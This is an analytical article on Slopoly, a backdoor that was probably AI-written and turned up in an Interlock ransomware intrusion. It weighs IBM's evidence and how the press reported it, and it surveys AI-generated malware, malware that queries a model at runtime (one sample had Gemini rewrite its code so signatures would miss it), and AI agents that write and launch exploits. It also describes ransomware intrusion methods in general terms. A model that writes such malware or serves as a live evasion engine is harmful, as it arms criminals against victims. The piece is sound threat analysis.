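# What the Slopoly case shows about AI-assisted cybercrime

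## Ransomware groups, their tools and three ways of using AI

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its files, usually by encrypting them, so that criminals can demand payment to restore access. Most ransomware groups now also steal data and threaten to publish it. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the EU police agency's assessment of online crime, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025.

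Slopoly is a small backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep sending commands to a machine after breaking in. A language model probably wrote it. IBM's threat intelligence team, X-Force, found it in one ransomware attack in early 2026, on a server that Hive0163 had broken into. Hive0163 is IBM's label for a cluster of criminals who steal data for extortion and deploy the Interlock ransomware; other firms use the name Interlock for the group itself. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks*, published on 12 March 2026, concludes from this and similar cases that the use of AI by prominent criminal groups marks the start of a fundamental shift. Judging that claim requires knowing what a backdoor contributes to a ransomware attack and what else criminals can do with a language model.

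### How an attack runs

Interlock is a convenient example because American investigators have described its attacks from beginning to end. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued the advisory, *#StopRansomware*, with the FBI and two other bodies in July 2025, drawing largely on FBI investigations.

Interlock usually gets in by tricking someone. The group has hidden malicious files on legitimate websites and disguised them as Chrome or Edge updates. It also uses ClickFix, in which a fake "prove you are human" page copies a malicious command to the visitor's clipboard, then tells the visitor to open the Windows Run box, paste, and press Enter, which runs the command. The intrusion in which IBM found Slopoly began with ClickFix. CISA describes the group's choice of victims as opportunistic, meaning that it attacks whichever ones it can get into.

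The next step is a backdoor that restarts at every login, in some cases under the name "Chrome Updater", and contacts a command and control (C2) server, the machine through which the intruder directs it. This first backdoor can be simple. Hive0163 uses one called NodeSnake, for which IBM lists eight commands, three of them only for downloading and running other programs. In the case IBM investigated, NodeSnake downloaded and ran InterlockRAT, a more capable backdoor that can give the intruder a live command line on the infected machine.

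The intruder then runs a script that lists the machine's configuration, services, drives and neighbours on the network. A credential stealer and a keylogger collect passwords, which the intruder can use to log in to other machines through Remote Desktop, much as the victim's own IT staff would. The goal is a domain administrator account, which controls the accounts and computers of a whole network.

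Interlock's intruders steal data before they encrypt it. They have browsed victims' cloud storage with Microsoft's Azure Storage Explorer and uploaded the stolen data with AzCopy, another Microsoft tool. The encryptor then generates a separate key for each file, encrypts the file, and encrypts that key with a public key. Only the criminals hold the matching private key, so victims can't recover the files even if they fully reverse-engineer the program. The encryptor skips the Windows system folders, presumably so that the machine can still display a ransom note.

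The ransom note gives the victim a code and an address on Tor, an anonymising network, but no price. The group makes its demand once the victim gets in touch. It threatens to publish the stolen data if it isn't paid, and CISA records that the group has carried out such threats. According to Europol, ransomware groups now rely more on this threat than on locked files to pressure victims, because companies have become better prepared for losing data than for seeing it published. Some groups steal data without encrypting it.

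### Who does what

A single attack may involve several groups of criminals who barely know one another. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, divides an attack into functions that criminals can sell to one another. Initial access brokers buy stolen passwords in bulk or scan the internet for vulnerable systems, check which of these let them in, estimate how much each victim is worth, and sell the useful access for thousands of dollars. Developers write the ransomware and supply it to affiliates, who carry out the intrusion and split the ransom with the developers.

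In this arrangement, called ransomware as a service, the developers usually also run the website that publishes stolen data and a portal for negotiating with victims. Affiliates do most of the work and take most of the money. Affiliates of Qilin, a dominant ransomware family in 2025, keep 80 to 85% of each payment, according to Europol.

Interlock doesn't fit the affiliate model well. Health-ISAC, an organisation through which healthcare bodies share information about attacks, classes it as a closed group in its *Threat Actor Profile* (2026), meaning that the people who deploy the ransomware do not rent it from someone else. IBM describes a slightly looser structure for Hive0163, with several shifting subclusters that have access to private malware members probably wrote at least in part. IBM also notes reports that the group relies on access brokers. In both accounts, the people who would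 save time by having a model write a backdoor are close to the people who would use it, which is less true of a Qilin affiliate who receives a finished kit.

### Custom malware and ordinary tools

Much of the software that intruders run is not malware. The table lists the Interlock group's own programs alongside tools that anyone can obtain, based on lists from CISA, IBM and Health-ISAC.

| Stage | The group's own malware | Built-in, commercial or publicly available tools |
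|---|---|---|
| Entry | Fake browser and security updates | PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool |
| Backdoor | NodeSnake, InterlockRAT, PowerShell backdoors | Cobalt Strike, SystemBC, AnyDesk, ScreenConnect |
| Exploration | Credential stealers, a keylogger | Windows system commands, Advanced IP Scanner, Remote Desktop, PuTTY, PsExec |
| Data theft | None named | Azure Storage Explorer, AzCopy, WinSCP |
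| Encryption | JunkFiction loader, Interlock encryptor | Windows Task Scheduler |

"Living off the land" means using tools already present on the victim's machines. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 report for the security firm Bitdefender, cites the firm's earlier analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, in which 84% of high-severity attacks involved this technique. Attackers like it because a company can block a known piece of malware everywhere but cannot easily ban PowerShell or the remote support software that its own staff depend on.

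Custom code matters most where an intruder needs to keep access and, later, to encrypt data. Even there it need not be expensive. The NCSC observed in 2023 that writing ransomware is not technically challenging, and that the source code of one family, Dharma, had gone on sale for as little as $2,000. Custom code helps an intruder evade signature-based detection, which recognises malware by matching known files or fragments of code and so misses a backdoor that nobody has seen before. Behaviour-based detection can still catch a new backdoor, because it looks at what a program does, and the backdoor has to contact its operator's server and run commands.

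Slopoly belongs in the table's backdoor row, where Hive0163 already had plenty of tools. A model that writes code could help with the middle column, but much less with the right-hand column, where the tools already exist and the work is deciding what to type next. To get help with those decisions, a criminal would have to use a model for something other than writing code.

### Three ways of using a language model

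A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write prose or working computer code from a description. If other software runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results, the model can carry out a task over many steps. Engineers call this arrangement an agent.

The simplest way to sort criminal uses of AI is by when the model runs. With AI-generated malware, the model runs only before the attack. It produces a script or program that then behaves like any other code. One example is VoidLink, a malware framework aimed at cloud systems, whose developer left planning documents and source code on an open server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded from those files that one person, directing an AI coding assistant, had probably gone from concept to a working program of more than 88,000 lines in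 about a week.

AI-integrated malware contacts a model while it runs on the victim's machine. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. The program requests a line of Windows commands for gathering documents and system information from a model hosted online, rather than carrying the commands in its own code, and executes them without any check. It was the first malware Google had seen query a language model in a live operation. Another program, PROMPTFLUX, sends its source code to Google's Gemini model to be rewritten so that detection signatures won't match it, though Google judged it experimental and unable to compromise a victim's network. Unlike ordinary malware, these programs depend on a model provider, which can cut them off if it notices them. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX.

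In an AI-operated attack, the model directs the intrusion by choosing a command, reading the result and adjusting, with or without a human approving each step. This class has developed fastest. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) noted criminal interest in agents and one tool advertised as having them, but reported no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks. Nine months later, Google had found a server running a set of agents that compared web applications before and after a security patch, located the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate that work with no human in the loop.

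Published schemes divide criminal uses of AI differently, so two firms can seem to disagree when they are only categorizing different things. Baciu's Bitdefender scheme also has three classes, but AI-integrated malware is not among them. In AI-generated attacks, a model writes the malware, often in bulk. In AI-assisted attacks, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. These two classes describe how criminals make malware, while the third, AI-operated attacks, describes who runs the intrusion. Baciu adds that real cases blur these distinctions, and that the case at hand, an intrusion into British schools, looked partly human and partly automated.

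IBM divides AI use into two chronological stages. The first is AI-generated malware. The second covers agents, AI-integrated malware and the use of models to make decisions while developing and testing advanced C2 frameworks. That last category explains why IBM lists VoidLink as a second-stage example, even though Check Point said it was not a fully AI-orchestrated attack. A model wrote VoidLink, so if malware is classified by when the model runs, it belongs with Slopoly, despite being much better. PromptLock, also on IBM's list, calls a model while it runs, but it was a New York University research prototype that the security firm ESET at first mistook for an active threat, as NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* recounts. IBM acknowledges that some of its examples are proofs of concept, but the list is still weaker evidence of criminal use than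 its length suggests.

Slopoly is AI-generated malware. The script waits for commands from a person and does not contact a model or make decisions. Bitdefender's finer distinction is harder to apply, because a finished script does not show how skilled its author was or how closely they guided the model.

### What IBM claimed

According to IBM, "evidence of AI adoption among high-profile cybercrime groups" is what "signals the start of a fundamental shift of dynamics within the threat landscape". People who quote the "fundamental shift" often attach it to Slopoly, but IBM discusses Slopoly in the next sentence. There, IBM calls the malware "relatively unspectacular" but says it shows how easily criminals can use AI to develop new frameworks "in a fraction of the time it used to take".

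"Unspectacular" describes the malware's sophistication, while the shift IBM describes is in speed, cost and numbers. IBM says explicitly that it does not yet expect AI to make malware noticeably more advanced. Unspectacular malware can still contribute to such a shift, but that possibility is not evidence for the shift, and a poor backdoor from one intrusion is only weak evidence.

Google's assessment from the month before looks like a contradiction and mostly isn't. Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote in February 2026 that it had not encountered experimental AI techniques that produced "revolutionary paradigm shifts in the threat landscape". Google was describing effects it had looked for and not found. IBM was describing a beginning, and a beginning is compatible with there being little to see yet. This also makes IBM's sentence hard to refute as it stands. It becomes testable once split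 into the four things that IBM's report asserts:

1. Prominent criminal groups are adopting AI. IBM offers Hive0163 and points to similar observations by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Finding AI-written code in many groups' attacks would support this, and so would records of the criminals using the models.

2. AI cuts the time it takes to develop malware. IBM gives no timings for Slopoly and did not recover the builder, the program that probably stamped out copies of it with different settings. VoidLink comes closer to a measurement, at about a week for a project whose documents laid out up to 30 weeks of work. But a model wrote that schedule too, so it is a poor guide to how long human programmers would have needed.

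3. Faster development changes the volume of attacks, and makes them harder to detect and to attribute, meaning to trace to a particular group. IBM expects "ephemeral malware", cheap enough to use once and rewrite, and points out that analysts often identify a group by its code. These effects can come apart. Throwaway code could defeat attribution without adding a single victim, and could slip past signatures while behaviour-based detection still catches it.

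4. Models that direct attacks come next. IBM expected groups to reach this stage at different times and acknowledged isolated early cases. The order is already untidy, since Google saw PROMPTSTEAL in use in June 2025, months before IBM found Slopoly. For ransomware, the test is whether the groups that began with AI-written code go on to let models run their intrusions.

The step from the second part to the third matters most. Writing malware faster should lead to more attacks if writing it was what limited ransomware groups. But if they were short of something else, such as access to networks or people to work through them by hand, a group could write its backdoors in an afternoon without attacking more victims.

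## What IBM found on the infected server

The intruders installed Slopoly late in the attack, when they already had two working backdoors in the victim's network. Any explanation of its purpose therefore depends on the order of events.

### The order of events

Someone at the victim organisation, which IBM does not name, fell for a ClickFix page, which led to infection with NodeSnake and then InterlockRAT. InterlockRAT has a live command line and can also open a SOCKS5 tunnel, which relays the intruders' traffic through the infected machine so that their connections appear to come from inside the victim's network.

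IBM's *Interlock and Rhysida within the ransomware ecosystem*, a longer study that covers events up to May 2026, reports that the group usually spreads from there by starting Remote Desktop sessions through InterlockRAT's command line. Sessions started this way look like local logins.

Hive0163 then used its backdoor to bring in Slopoly, along with AzCopy and Advanced IP Scanner, which finds other machines on the network. IBM places Slopoly in "the later stages of the attack" and says it kept the group's access to one server open for more than a week. The attack also involved the Interlock encryptor, wrapped in a program called JunkFiction that hides it from security software. IBM gives no dates for the steps, so it isn't clear how long before the encryption the group brought in Slopoly, or whether the intruders had already stolen the data when they did so.

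This sequence is also why IBM links Slopoly to Hive0163, since the group's known malware delivered it. IBM does not report any code shared between Slopoly and the group's other backdoors.

### What the script does

Slopoly is a PowerShell script that forms the client half of a C2 framework. The other half runs on the intruders' server. IBM thinks a builder produced the script, because it contains a timestamp and the kind of fixed settings a builder fills in, such as a session number, the server's address and the intervals between messages. The builder put the script in a folder that looks like part of Windows and created a scheduled task to keep the backdoor running. The task is called "Runtime Broker", which is also the name of a genuine Windows process.

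Once running, Slopoly collects the machine's public internet address and name, the user's name and whether the script has administrator rights. It sends these to the intruder's server every 30 seconds in a message called a heartbeat, so the intruder can see that the machine is still available. Every 50 seconds it checks for a command. If there is one, Slopoly runs it through the Windows command prompt and sends back the output. It also keeps a detailed log on the victim's disk.

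Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, a malware analyst at IBM, pointed out in IT Brew's *AI-generated malware off to a sloppy start for ransomware actors, IBM says* (2026) that even a simple PowerShell backdoor lets an attacker run commands, download more malware, steal data and move to other machines. But Slopoly is clumsy. An operator may wait up to 50 seconds for the script to pick up each command. If it runs without interruption, it also contacts its server about 4,600 times a day at regular intervals, a pattern that network monitoring can detect.

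Comments in the code describe the script as a "Polymorphic C2 Persistence Client". Polymorphic malware changes its own code from one copy to the next to avoid signature detection, which Slopoly can't do. IBM says the builder may give each new copy different settings and function names, but this is standard for malware builders, and the script stays the same after it reaches the victim.

Hive0163 was already varying its tools in this way. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon threat intelligence teams identify Interlock ransomware campaign targeting enterprise firewalls*, published six days after IBM's report, analyzes a server that the group had left exposed. The group had modified most of the scripts and programs it sent to different targets, so tools that did the same job had different file fingerprints. Amazon does not mention AI in connection with any of this.

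### Did a language model write it?

IBM says its analysis "strongly suggests" a language model developed the script, and elsewhere calls this likely. It gives no probability and mentions no detection software. IBM bases the conclusion on an analyst's reading of the code, which has extensive comments, logging, error handling, accurately named variables, an unused function called Jitter and the inflated description.

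Programming teachers ask for all of the first four traits, and a programmer who shows one is more likely to show the others, so the traits are closer to one clue, tidy code, than to four. Careful people write tidy code too. In *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors, the median human solution to a programming problem has one comment line, but a few have extreme numbers of them. Comments can also make machine-written code look human to a detector. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in a competition to detect machine-written code, the detector labelled a heavily commented GPT-4 function as human because the function resembled a tutorial. It also labelled a terse human function as machine-written, partly because the function had no comments.

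Tidy code is more telling in malware than in a programming exercise, because comments and clear names help whoever analyses a captured backdoor. This group's developers usually try to make that analysis hard, so a neatly commented script is out of character for them. The JavaScript backdoor that AWS recovered was obfuscated, or deliberately made hard to read. JunkFiction goes further and scatters small pieces of working code among long stretches of harmless junk.

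Still, a model is only one explanation for that. A less careful member of the group could have written Slopoly, or someone could have adapted a template meant for system administrators and kept its comments. IBM does not mention looking for a public script that Slopoly might derive from. The group also uses some plain code elsewhere. According to IBM, the newest versions of the JunkFiction downloader have dropped their obfuscation and run a short PowerShell script, probably because this avoids detection better.

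The log file is similarly ambiguous. A record of the backdoor's activity on the victim's disk helps investigators more than an intruder. A model trained on ordinary business software might add one by default, but a human developer who was still debugging the program would also want one.

Jitter, in a backdoor, normally means random variation in the time between messages, which makes the traffic less regular and harder to spot. Slopoly contains a function with this name but never uses it. IBM suggests that the function may be left over from repeated rounds of prompting, in which a model added it and a later revision stopped calling it. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) offers some support for the general idea. It compared human and machine versions of more than 500,000 functions and found that the models more often left things unused. One model, Qwen,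 produced 213,264 unused arguments (values that a function receives) across 285,249 Python samples. But the study examined functions in isolation, so it could not measure how often a model writes a whole function that nothing calls. The models were also older than those available in 2026, and none of the code was PowerShell.

Human programmers leave things unfinished too. The command list for Hive0163's own InterlockRAT malware includes an entry called INITIALIZE, which IBM marks as "Not implemented". IBM does not suggest that a model wrote InterlockRAT.

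The script's inflated description of itself as polymorphic is probably the best single clue that a model wrote it. A criminal selling malware has an obvious reason to exaggerate in an advertisement, but less reason to in a comment that only colleagues were supposed to read. A model asked for polymorphic malware could easily have put the word in the comments without delivering the feature. But if the builder does vary each copy, a human developer might have called the whole framework polymorphic and carried the word over to the client.

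Research on larger collections of code suggests that IBM's general approach is sound but that a single script is difficult to judge. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared human code with code from several models and could statistically separate the two in every language it covered. The models' functions had about half as many lines and more formulaic wording, but these are averages over many programs and may not hold for any one script.

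*From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested a newer detector on human code from before AI assistance became widespread. The detector wrongly flagged 17% of lines and 9 to 10% of blocks as AI-written, about ten times its error rate for whole files. Style in a small fragment of code is therefore weak evidence of AI authorship, and a whole program provides better evidence.

Slopoly is also the kind of code on which detectors do worst. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) assembled two million samples from people and 77 models for *AICD Bench* and found detection "far below practical usability", particularly for unfamiliar languages and for code that people and models had written together. PowerShell is not among the benchmark's nine languages. Experienced malware analysts may well do better than detectors because they know what criminals' scripts normally look like, but nobody has measured how much better.

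IBM's conclusion is more likely right than wrong. It is plausible, since *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) found that models can write PowerShell malware that behaves as intended. It is harder to tell how much of the work the model did. The same traits could appear if a model wrote everything from a one-line request, or if an experienced developer designed the framework and had a model fill in the functions. IBM had only the finished script to go by, without planning documents like the ones Check Point had for VoidLink.

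### What IBM did not have

Without the builder, IBM could not see how much copies of Slopoly differ from one another, or whether a model wrote the builder too. IBM also lacked the server software. Outsiders had seen a login page on the Slopoly server while it was active, and IBM reproduces a screenshot credited to a user on X, but little can be learned about the program from its login page. If a person spent weeks writing the server software, using AI to write the client would have saved only a small part of the total effort.

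IBM also could not recover any command that the intruders ran through Slopoly in more than a week of access. This is the most serious gap in understanding the attack, because the script was fully functional and stayed in place, but there is no evidence of what anyone did with it.

IBM could not identify the model either. It suggests that the script's quality points to "a less advanced model", but this inference is weak because a good model can also produce mediocre code when given a short or careless request. The variable names make the script's malicious purpose clear, so any safeguards the model had did not stop it from writing the code.

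IBM has no prompts, drafts or start and end dates for the work on Slopoly. Its claim that AI shortens development may well be true, but IBM bases it on general knowledge of what coding models can do.

If IBM is right about the authorship, a prominent ransomware group put AI-written malware on a real victim's server, and it worked for more than a week. This single case doesn't show how often that happens. IBM does not say how many other ransomware cases it examined over the same period without finding AI-written code, and an unusual script is more likely to lead to a public report than a routine intrusion.

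IBM also sells services that a growing threat would make more attractive. Its report advertises a 30-day trial of its threat intelligence product, and the same page promotes its threat detection services. This calls for more caution about IBM's forecasts than about its description of the script, because IBM calls the script "mediocre at best". IBM also published the server's address and uploaded a redacted copy of the script to VirusTotal, a service for sharing suspicious files, so other analysts can check some of the technical account. IBM is the only source for the order of events on the victim's network.

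### A test or a spare

IBM explains Slopoly's late arrival by suggesting that Hive0163 was using it in something like a "live-fire exercise". On this reading, the group wanted to test a new framework under real conditions, and a network it already controlled was a safe place to do so. If Slopoly crashed or security software caught it, the other backdoors would probably still work. IBM bases this explanation on the late deployment and the presence of those other backdoors.

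Both are equally consistent with the more ordinary explanation that Slopoly was a backup way into the network. Ransomware groups often install several in case defenders find one. AWS found that Interlock had built the same backdoor in JavaScript and Java, and describes the group's additional use of ScreenConnect, a commercial remote support program, as "buying insurance". Infosecurity Magazine's *AWS Warns Hackers Have Abused Cisco Firewall Zero-Day Since January* likewise calls ScreenConnect a backup entry point. Installing a backup late is not unusual either. In an infection chain that IBM links to Rhysida, a ransomware operation with suspected ties to Interlock, the operators deployed a second copy of a backdoor called Supper, with new servers, five days after the first.

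The choice of server slightly supports the idea that Slopoly was a spare. NodeSnake and InterlockRAT carry lists of addresses that mostly run through Cloudflare, a company that relays internet traffic, while Slopoly used its own domain, so a defender who blocked the other two would not have cut it off. But a separate server would also suit a developer testing an unfinished framework, since a mistake there would not expose the group's main infrastructure.

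The missing command record would probably have shown whether the group was testing the backdoor or keeping it as a backup. A few trivial commands followed by silence would suggest a test, while no commands at all would suggest a backup the group never needed. Both could also be true, because a group testing a new backdoor loses nothing by leaving it in place as a backup.

Later evidence is little help in judging whether the test succeeded. IBM's longer study mentions the early 2026 intrusion as one that led to NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and Interlock, but leaves out Slopoly. Slopoly is also missing from the study's lists of the group's tools, which include files from two servers that Hive0163 probably operated. If the test had succeeded, one might expect to see the framework again. But IBM says its list of files is not exhaustive, and if criminals do start to use malware once and throw it away,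 as IBM predicts, we shouldn't expect a second sighting even after a successful test.

### What Slopoly added

The table compares the three backdoors from the intrusion, using IBM's descriptions.

| | NodeSnake | InterlockRAT | Slopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language in this attack | JavaScript | JavaScript | PowerShell |
| Runs single commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live command line | No | Yes | No |
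| Relays traffic into the network | No | Yes | No |
| Can update itself | Yes | Yes | Not described |
| Servers | Several, with backups | Several, with backups | One domain listed |

Nothing in the last column gave the intruders a new ability. Slopoly may have given them a backup, because its unfamiliar code and separate server might have survived if defenders had removed everything else.

Slopoly could have mattered more if it was the group's only permanent foothold on the server. ClickFix works on people browsing the web, usually at their own computers, whereas IBM found Slopoly on a server. IBM doesn't say whether NodeSnake or InterlockRAT was also running there. Even if neither was, stolen passwords and Remote Desktop could have given the group another way in.

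Hive0163 already had people who could write malware. IBM found strong similarities between NodeSnake, InterlockRAT, Supper and the JunkFiction downloader, and thinks they share an original codebase or some developers. Supper and the Interlock encryptor delete themselves with the same small embedded file. The staging servers also held other backdoors, including SystemBC and the open-source tool Sliver, as well as password stealers and exploits for gaining higher privileges on Windows.

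The group has often reached victims through TAG-124, a network of compromised websites that redirects visitors to malicious pages. IBM also suspects links to former developers from the group behind Trickbot and Conti, two of the best-known names in cybercrime of the early 2020s. Cisco Talos suggested with low confidence that Interlock grew out of Rhysida. IBM found further overlaps in the two groups' tools but says their exact relationship is unknown.

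So the group behind Slopoly could have written a backdoor without AI, though the person who made this one might not have been able to. An operator who breaks into networks but doesn't program could have used a model to make the tool without asking the group's developers. IBM's evidence isn't enough to tell whether this happened or a developer used a model to save time.

### The Cisco flaw

At about the same time, Interlock had something much more valuable: an undisclosed flaw in Cisco's Secure Firewall Management Center, which companies use to control their firewalls from one place. According to AWS, the group began exploiting it on 26 January 2026. The flaw, CVE-2026-20131, let an attacker without a password run code with full control of the system, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. Cisco disclosed it on 4 March, more than five weeks after the attacks began. A flaw that attackers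 exploit before the vendor has disclosed or fixed it is called a zero-day, and even companies that install every update promptly have no patch for it.

Amazon found the early attacks in records from its honeypots, decoy systems meant to attract intruders. Its researchers then posed as a machine that the exploit had compromised. Interlock's system sent instructions to download a malicious Linux program, and the server hosting that program held the group's whole toolkit, sorted into folders by target. The ransom note and negotiation site matched Interlock's. Amazon's list of files and IBM's list from the staging servers also include an identical copy of Certify, a public tool for abusing Windows certificates, a small sign that the two firms were looking at the same group.

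Reports differ on how firmly Cisco confirmed the attacks. The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure* reported that Cisco had updated its advisory on 18 March to confirm exploitation, while The Stack's *Cisco firewall 0day exploited in ransomware attacks* quoted Cisco's phrase as "attempted exploitation". Amazon does not say how many organisations the group broke into through the flaw, and nothing connects the flaw to the victim in IBM's case, where the intruders got in through ClickFix.

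Even so, Slopoly seems less important than the Cisco flaw. The flaw could get Interlock into new networks before their owners had a patch to install, while Slopoly could help it stay in a network where it already had two other backdoors. Interlock had also done a great deal of damage before either appeared. By IBM's count, it claimed around 80 victims in 2025, and The Record reports that the group's attack on the city of St. Paul that year led Minnesota's governor to call in the National Guard.

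## How the security press and analysts responded

Most people who heard of Slopoly in March 2026 probably read a short news item rather than IBM's report. A fair summary needed to include IBM's qualifications that a model had only "likely" written the script and that the script was poor. Summaries included the point about quality more often than the word "likely".

### From "likely" to "confirmed"

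The Hacker News (2026) described the malware as "suspected" to be AI-generated, quoted IBM's assessment of it as "unspectacular", and noted that the commands the intruders ran were unknown. Cyber Security News included "likely" in its headline, *IBM Uncovers ‘Slopoly,’ Likely AI-Generated Malware*.

More often, the headline was firmer than the article. In Fixed Intel's republished copy, *AI-generated Slopoly malware used in Interlock ransomware attack*, BleepingComputer's article says "likely created using generative AI tools", but the headline just says "AI-generated". The same mismatch appears in SC Media's *AI-generated malware Slopoly used in Interlock ransomware attacks*, a brief based on BleepingComputer's article, and in Enterprise Security Tech's *AI-Generated Malware Slopoly Linked to Interlock Ransomware Attack*. In *AI-assisted Slopoly malware powers Hive0163’s ransomware campaigns*,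 written for Security Affairs, Paganini (2026) quoted IBM's "likely" but left out its remarks about quality. Teiss' *Cyber criminals observed using AI-generated malware in ransomware attacks* first presents AI authorship as fact, then adds "likely" a paragraph later.

IT Brew and CIO Dive, two trade sites for IT staff, dropped the word, but both said the code was poor. *AI-Generated Slopoly Malware Used in Hive0163 Ransomware Attacks*, an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of AI incidents, omits both the word and the point about the code's quality.

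| Account | Kept "likely" or similar? | Kept the poor quality? | Quoted anyone outside IBM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cyber Security News | Yes | Partly | No |
| Paganini, Security Affairs | In the text | No | No |
| BleepingComputer, in Fixed Intel's copy | In the text | Yes | No |
| SC Media | In the text | Yes | No |
| Enterprise Security Tech | In the text | Partly | Two security vendors' staff |
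| Teiss | After the opening | Yes | No |
| IT Brew | No | Yes | An analyst at Huntress |
| CIO Dive | No | Yes | No, but cited a Palo Alto Networks report |
| OECD | No | No | No |

The OECD entry classes Slopoly as an AI incident on the grounds that the model's use "directly led to harm". Its text is labelled "AI generated" and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. IBM's evidence doesn't establish that the model's use directly led to harm, since the intruders had two other working backdoors and may never have sent Slopoly a command. A headline that omits "likely" does little damage by itself, but this short entry may matter more because people who later count AI incidents will count Slopoly as a certain case.

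Several accounts also attributed more to Slopoly than IBM did. BleepingComputer's opening sentence says the malware let an attacker stay on the server for more than a week "and steal data", and SC Media wrote that it was "facilitating significant data exfiltration". IBM recovered none of the commands, so it could not tie Slopoly to any theft, and AzCopy, which the intruders also brought in, is the more obvious tool for stealing data. Fixed Intel's copy of the BleepingComputer article credits Slopoly with commands for running three types of file and for updating itself. Those commands closely match IBM's list for NodeSnake, so someone seems to have mixed up the two backdoors.

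Daily Security Review's *Slopoly Malware Linked to Interlock Ransomware Attack* went further and listed "dynamic evasion techniques" and "advanced persistence mechanisms" among Slopoly's features. IBM had written that the script had no advanced techniques. Slopoly persists through an ordinary scheduled task.

Katai, an IT consultant, wrote in *AI-Written Malware Is Here*, a guide for small businesses, that IBM had "confirmed the first production AI-generated malware in a live ransomware attack". IBM had said only that the malware was likely AI-generated. The guide is otherwise one of the more thoughtful accounts, and it points out that the group was adding the script to its existing tools, not replacing them. But it also recommends security products through links that can earn Katai a commission, and a confirmed first helps sell those products more than a poor-quality backdoor that was probably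 AI-generated.

Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM Reports AI-Generated Malware Accelerates Hacking Activity*, which follows CIO Dive's brief closely, called Slopoly an "autonomously coded" backdoor. IBM could not tell how much a person had guided the model, and a reader could easily take the phrase to mean malware that writes itself.

The most careful account appeared on VPNCentral, a consumer site about VPN services. *IBM links likely AI-generated Slopoly malware to Interlock ransomware attack* has a section on why the "AI-generated" label needs care, and explains that IBM found strong signs that a model helped write the malware, but no proof.

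Cyber Security News wrote that Slopoly shows attackers "no longer need deep programming knowledge" to make working malware. That may be true in general, but Hive0163 is a bad example because it already had people who could write better backdoors than this one. CIO Dive said reports like IBM's showed a "continuing failure of AI companies" to stop their models from helping criminals. But IBM doesn't know which model the group used, or whether that model had any safeguards. If the group ran an open model with its safeguards removed, no company could have refused the request.

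Teiss attached the "fundamental shift" to Slopoly itself, whereas CIO Dive, like IBM, attached it to criminal groups' adoption of AI.

### What named specialists said

IT Brew did the most original reporting. It asked Agnes Ramos-Beauchamp, the IBM malware analyst, about the script's quality, and she called its mediocrity "likely temporary". She expected attackers to get better at prompting as the models improved, and future scripts to have better obfuscation and evasion.

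Her forecast goes a little beyond IBM's report. IBM did not yet expect AI to bring noticeable gains in sophistication, though the word "yet" makes the two views compatible. Her forecast was also fairly safe. IBM thought that a less advanced model had written Slopoly, so a criminal could have improved on it in March 2026 just by using a better model. VoidLink, a much larger framework that one developer probably built with an AI assistant, was already an example of what more sophisticated AI-assisted malware could look like. Better obfuscation might change little for this group, though, because its developers could already hide code well.

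Anna Pham, an analyst at the managed security firm Huntress, gave IT Brew the only outside account based on other intrusions. She said she was seeing attackers use AI to help write backdoors and similar implants in scripting languages. In her experience, models could write such scripts effectively but could not yet write complex malware in languages like Go and Rust, which "requires a lot of tuning from the threat-actor side".

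Pham's observation supports the first part of IBM's claim, that criminals are adopting AI, without depending on IBM's reading of Slopoly. It also fits Slopoly itself, which is written in PowerShell, the sort of language she meant. Huntress sells protection against such attacks, but her remark about complex malware is unlikely to be a sales pitch because it makes the threat sound smaller. VoidLink doesn't clearly contradict her. Its developer directed the work through detailed plans, which is a kind of tuning, although finishing in about a week suggests that the amount of tuning needed was falling quickly.

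The two specialists in Enterprise Security Tech's article each recommended the kind of defence that his employer sells. Mayank Kumar, an engineer at DeepTempo, called Slopoly "a pattern, not an anomaly" and attacks of this sort "likely an epidemic". He said defenders need "adaptive, behavior-based systems", which DeepTempo sells. IBM also recommends behaviour-based detection, so the advice may well be good, but one script is not enough evidence for an epidemic. Unit 42 later had 405 AI-linked samples to work with, Kovacs (2026) reported in August in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*.

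Kumar supported his point with a statistic that over 60% of attacks involve "previously unseen techniques". Slopoly doesn't fit that category because, although its code was new, it ran through PowerShell and a scheduled task, which intruders have used for many years. His comment is also only partly independent, because its sentence about an "emerging arms race between adversarial AI and defenders" repeats IBM's almost word for word.

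Darryl Baker of Netwrix, which sells identity and data security software, gave a more useful response. He agreed that AI speeds up malware development and thought the greater risk was that attackers could test more variants. But he added that malware is "rarely the root cause of a successful ransomware attack". He thought most attacks succeed because intruders take over accounts with too many privileges and use them to reach sensitive data. That view helps sell his employer's products, but it also agrees with what American investigators had found in Interlock's attacks, which relied heavily on stolen passwords and Remote Desktop.

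Another vendor, Hive Pro, went further in its customer advisory *AI-Assisted Slopoly Backdoor Powers Interlock Ransomware Intrusion*, which calls the backdoor "a significant evolution in ransomware attack methodologies". That description is hard to reconcile with the discoverers' view that the script was mediocre.

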